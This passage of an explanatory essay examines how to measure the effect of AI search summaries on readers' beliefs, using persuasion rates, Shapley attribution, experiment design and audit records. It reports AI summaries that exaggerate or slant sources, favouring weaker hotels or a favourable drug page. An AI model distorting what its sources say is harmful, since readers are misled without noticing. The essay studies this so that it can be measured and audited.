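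With AI answers, the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, the share that led to a click on an article cited in the answer was 14 points higher, and the share that led to a follow-up search without a click was 11 points higher. Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall. The AI answers therefore replaced some reading and led to other reading. The only reliable way to include both effects in the baseline is to let a randomly chosen group search without the AI.

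### When the AI also chooses the source

A search assistant can change people's beliefs by choosing a different page as well as by rewording the page it chooses. In this invented example, the AI chooses a page about drug X that is more favourable than the one people would usually find.

| | Faithful summary | The AI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Page people would usually find | 44% | 45% |
| Page the AI chose | 47% | 52% |

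The total change is 8 points, from 44% to 52%. If we change the page first and then the wording, the page accounts for 3 points and the wording for 5. If we change the wording first, the page accounts for 7 points and the wording for 1. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the AI exaggerates more when it has a favourable page to work from.

Banks face the same problem when they explain why a new forecast differs from the last one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that changing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole gap, but the order can greatly alter how much of it is attributed to each input. One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's contribution over every possible order. Here it attributes 5 points to the page and 3 to the wording.

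*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also describes an alternative that follows the order in which causes operate. A search assistant finds a page before it writes about it, so this method attributes 3 points to the page and 5 to the wording. It requires fewer comparisons than the Shapley value, which needs a result for every combination of changes.

A provider deciding what to fix should ask how much each correction would lower belief. Correcting only the wording would lower it from 52% to 47%, and correcting only the choice of page would lower it from 52% to 45%. These reductions of 5 and 7 points add up to 12, although the total change was only 8. The sum counts 4 points twice, because they arise only when the favourable page and the exaggerated wording occur together, so either correction would remove them.

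Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after each of two other texts, an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The researchers had edited Amazon's real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each.

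The summary moved attitudes about 0.89 points in its own direction on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and about 0.39 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Many companies put their summary above the reviews, which likely gives it more influence than it would have below them.

Asking readers what influenced them would not be enough to determine how much the AI changed their beliefs. Wang and colleagues found that participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

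### What the experiments can separate

None of the main experiments measures every step.

| Experiment | What people saw | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Nothing, an original article or an AI article | The effect of each article, though the AI's was not a summary |
| Alessa and colleagues | A review or an AI summary of it | Y_A − Y_S, which combines condensing with the AI's changes |
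| Xu and colleagues | Search results, with or without a one-sided summary | What the summary adds when the source is still visible |
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia's account or an AI account | The difference between two accounts of the same events |
| Wang and colleagues | A product description, then a summary and reviews in either order | What each text adds to what people have already read |
| Lee and colleagues | Search with or without AI answers | What people read, but not what they believe |

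The missing condition is a faithful summary of the same source, which would separate the effect of shortening a text from the effect of changing what it says.

An experiment that measured all three steps would randomly assign people to four groups, one for each row of the drug X table, and ask them the same question. It should use many sources, because a single odd text could otherwise determine the result. To also measure the effect of the AI's choice of page, it would need two more groups, one reading a faithful summary of the page people would usually find and the other reading the AI's wording of it.

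The two summaries should also look alike. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. If only the AI summary had links, its effect would include the effect of the links. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the question and the source articles fixed while independently varying the answer and the position of its citations.

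The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between the two summaries. For the same chance of detecting the 1-point effect of condensing, it would need about 39,000 in each group. Most researchers could therefore measure a large distortion but not the smaller effects of an ordinary summary.

### The persuasion rate

A change of 12 points means more when most people already agree, because fewer are left to convince. Economists who study the media allow for this with the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define as

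f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do or believe something, and e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message. The last term, y₀, is the share who would have done or believed it without the message.

In the drug X example, everyone in one group reads the AI summary and nobody in the other does, so f = 100 × 0.12/0.60 = 20%. The summary convinced one in five of the people who did not already believe the drug worked. By the same calculation, the original propaganda had a persuasion rate of about 30%, and GPT-3's version about 25%.

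The persuasion rate also accounts for people who never see the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a campaign that posts reminders to vote and raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received a reminder, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. This correction is useful for AI search because many searches produce no summary. Turning summaries on for a group of users might barely change the group's average belief even if the summaries strongly affected the people who saw them.

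The formula assumes that exposure is random and that the message persuades everyone it could persuade at the same rate. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, found that this common measure generally does not give the true persuasion rate of any group of people. The published version adds that the measure often overstates the true rate.

A message can also put some people off. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) praises the persuasion rate for avoiding "preaching to the converted", but it gets a single figure by assuming that a message pushes people in only one direction. If the drug X summary convinced 15 people in 100 and put off 3 who had believed in the drug, the net change would still be 12 points, but the share of unbelievers it convinced would be 15/60, or 25%, not 20%.

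When someone has already acted on a belief, it is more useful to ask the reverse question of how many of the people who now believe that drug X works would not have believed it without the text. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) calls this kind of figure a backward persuasion rate. It divides the same change in belief by the number of people who believe after reading. For the AI summary, the rate is 12/52, or 23%, compared with reading nothing, and 5/52, or about 10%, compared with reading a faithful summary. If a patient takes drug X after reading the AI summary, then based on these figures alone, there is roughly a one in ten chance that a faithful summary would have left her unconvinced.

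### Why the baseline is hard to find

The same source can be summarized faithfully in different ways. One careful writer might mention the two patients who went to hospital, while another might omit them to save space. If belief is 52% after the AI's summary, 45% after the first writer's and 49% after the second's, the part due to the AI's changes is either 7 points or 3. Researchers could ask several people to write summaries without seeing the AI's version, then report the range.

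People also choose their own questions, and someone who searches for "drug X benefits" may already believe the drug works. Comparing her with someone who never searched would wrongly attribute that belief to the AI. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates as Pew, makes no causal claims because its data come from observing people rather than assigning them to see summaries.

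Researchers can avoid the problem by letting people type a question and then randomly choosing which answer they see. But this works only for the first question. The Washington Post readers who saw AI answers later searched more, so their later questions were partly an effect of the AI.

The source may also contain AI-written text. *Generative propaganda* studies a propaganda site that began using AI tools, which helped it publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. If an assistant summarises one of these articles faithfully, the decomposition assigns the whole change in belief to the source. That correctly describes what this assistant added, but it misses any effect of the AI tools used to produce the article.

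Repeated exposure also makes the AI's effect on belief hard to measure. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how campaigns could have ChatGPT reword one message many times while keeping its meaning. A reader might mistake ten such copies for ten independent sources, and an experiment that shows each person only one text can't measure the effect of that mistake.

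The group that reads nothing is also becoming less useful as a baseline. If its members have already read AI summaries about drug X at home, their 40% includes the effect of those summaries. A new experiment would then find a small effect partly because the AI had already changed people's minds.

### Small shifts and large audiences

A change too small to see in one person can still matter across a population. The history study's plain AI summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, which no reader could notice in herself. But if a summary makes one more person in 200 believe that drug X works, 50,000 more people will believe it among ten million readers, assuming the effect lasts.

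The overall change in belief also depends on whether many texts lean the same way. Suppose 1,000 writers with equal audiences each shift their readers' belief by 5 points, with the direction random for each writer. Most of these shifts cancel out, so the average shift across all readers will typically be only about 0.16 points. If one AI system serves the same readers and always shifts belief by half a point in the same direction, the average shift is 0.5 points, about three times as large, even though the AI's slant is a tenth of each writer's.

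Even a consistent slant does not affect everyone equally. Quan found that AI summaries made hotels sound better, with the largest gains for the worst hotels, and warns that this gives lower-quality sellers an advantage. If every hotel had gained the same amount, customers could still compare them.

These effects are hard to detect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, some of whom were assigned to see a retailer's advertisements. That group's purchases were 3% higher than the control group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detecting a half-point change in belief about drug X would take about 157,000 people in each group. The companies that run AI search could easily run an experiment that large, but few outsiders could.

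A shared source can also have benefits. Lee and colleagues found that AI answers raised readers' consumption of widely read topics by 69%, while attention also spread to less popular ones. They see this as evidence against the fear that AI search leaves people with less in common. But the 69% figure counts every displayed answer as consumed, even if the reader scrolled past it. When only opened articles are counted, 35.1% of readers with AI answers reached a widely read topic, compared with 36.9% of readers without them.

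The study also inferred each answer's topics from the articles that answer cited, so it does not show whether the answers framed those topics fairly. Readers may have more facts in common, or they may share a slant.

### Cause, fault and intent

Whether a text changes a belief is separate from whether it is faulty. In the drug X example, the faithful summary raises belief from 40% to 47%, and no one is at fault, because informing people should sometimes change their beliefs. "Yes, drug X works" misreports the clinic's note even if its only reader already believed in the drug, so their belief doesn't change.

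An effect on opinion is not evidence that the company wanted one. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. Propaganda clearly fits this definition, but the plain summaries in the history study fit it less well. Daniel Karell, who co-wrote the study, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the tool influenced people although "nobody has prompted the tool to try to persuade you of anything".

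People can make a model's text more persuasive without writing any of it. Goldstein and colleagues improved the instructions and examples they gave GPT-3, then chose the best of its three articles on each topic. Agreement rose from 43.5% to 52.7%, which was higher than for the original propaganda. Part of this gain is probably luck, because they used the survey results to choose the best articles. Still, a person who keeps asking until the model produces something convincing helps cause its effect on readers, and clearly intends that effect.

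A court may also decline to hold a company responsible for a belief that its text caused. The Munich court refused to ban a claim that readers could only infer from the AI Overviews, and measuring how many readers inferred it would not by itself have changed the legal test.

### What records would an auditor need?

To find out what a particular answer did, an outside auditor would have to reconstruct both the answer and its alternatives.

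| Record | What an auditor could do with it | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question and earlier messages | Separate the user's slant from the system's | The provider and the user |
| The pages retrieved, as they read at the time | Write a faithful summary and test other choices of source | The provider; publishers may have old versions of their own pages |
| The model version, instructions and settings | Run the system again with one thing changed | The provider |
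| The exact text shown, with its links and position | Test what people actually read | The provider, and the user if she saved it |
| How many people saw it, and in which test group | Estimate the total effect | The provider |

Asking the question again is a poor substitute for these records. The model may choose different words each time, the pages may have changed, and the company may have replaced the model. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* has this weakness in its click data, because it collected the result pages after people had made their searches.

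Cooperation with a company helps researchers, but they still have to trust the company. Lee and colleagues had detailed data from the Washington Post, yet they relied on the newspaper's word that it had assigned readers to groups without regard to their characteristics.

Only the provider can probably collect every record in the table, though it may not keep them all. It also has the most to lose if the records show a slant. Publishing everything would expose people's searches about their health or politics, so it would be better to give auditors a random sample with names removed and let them test the original model version inside the provider's systems. The auditor should choose the sample, because the provider could leave out the worst examples.
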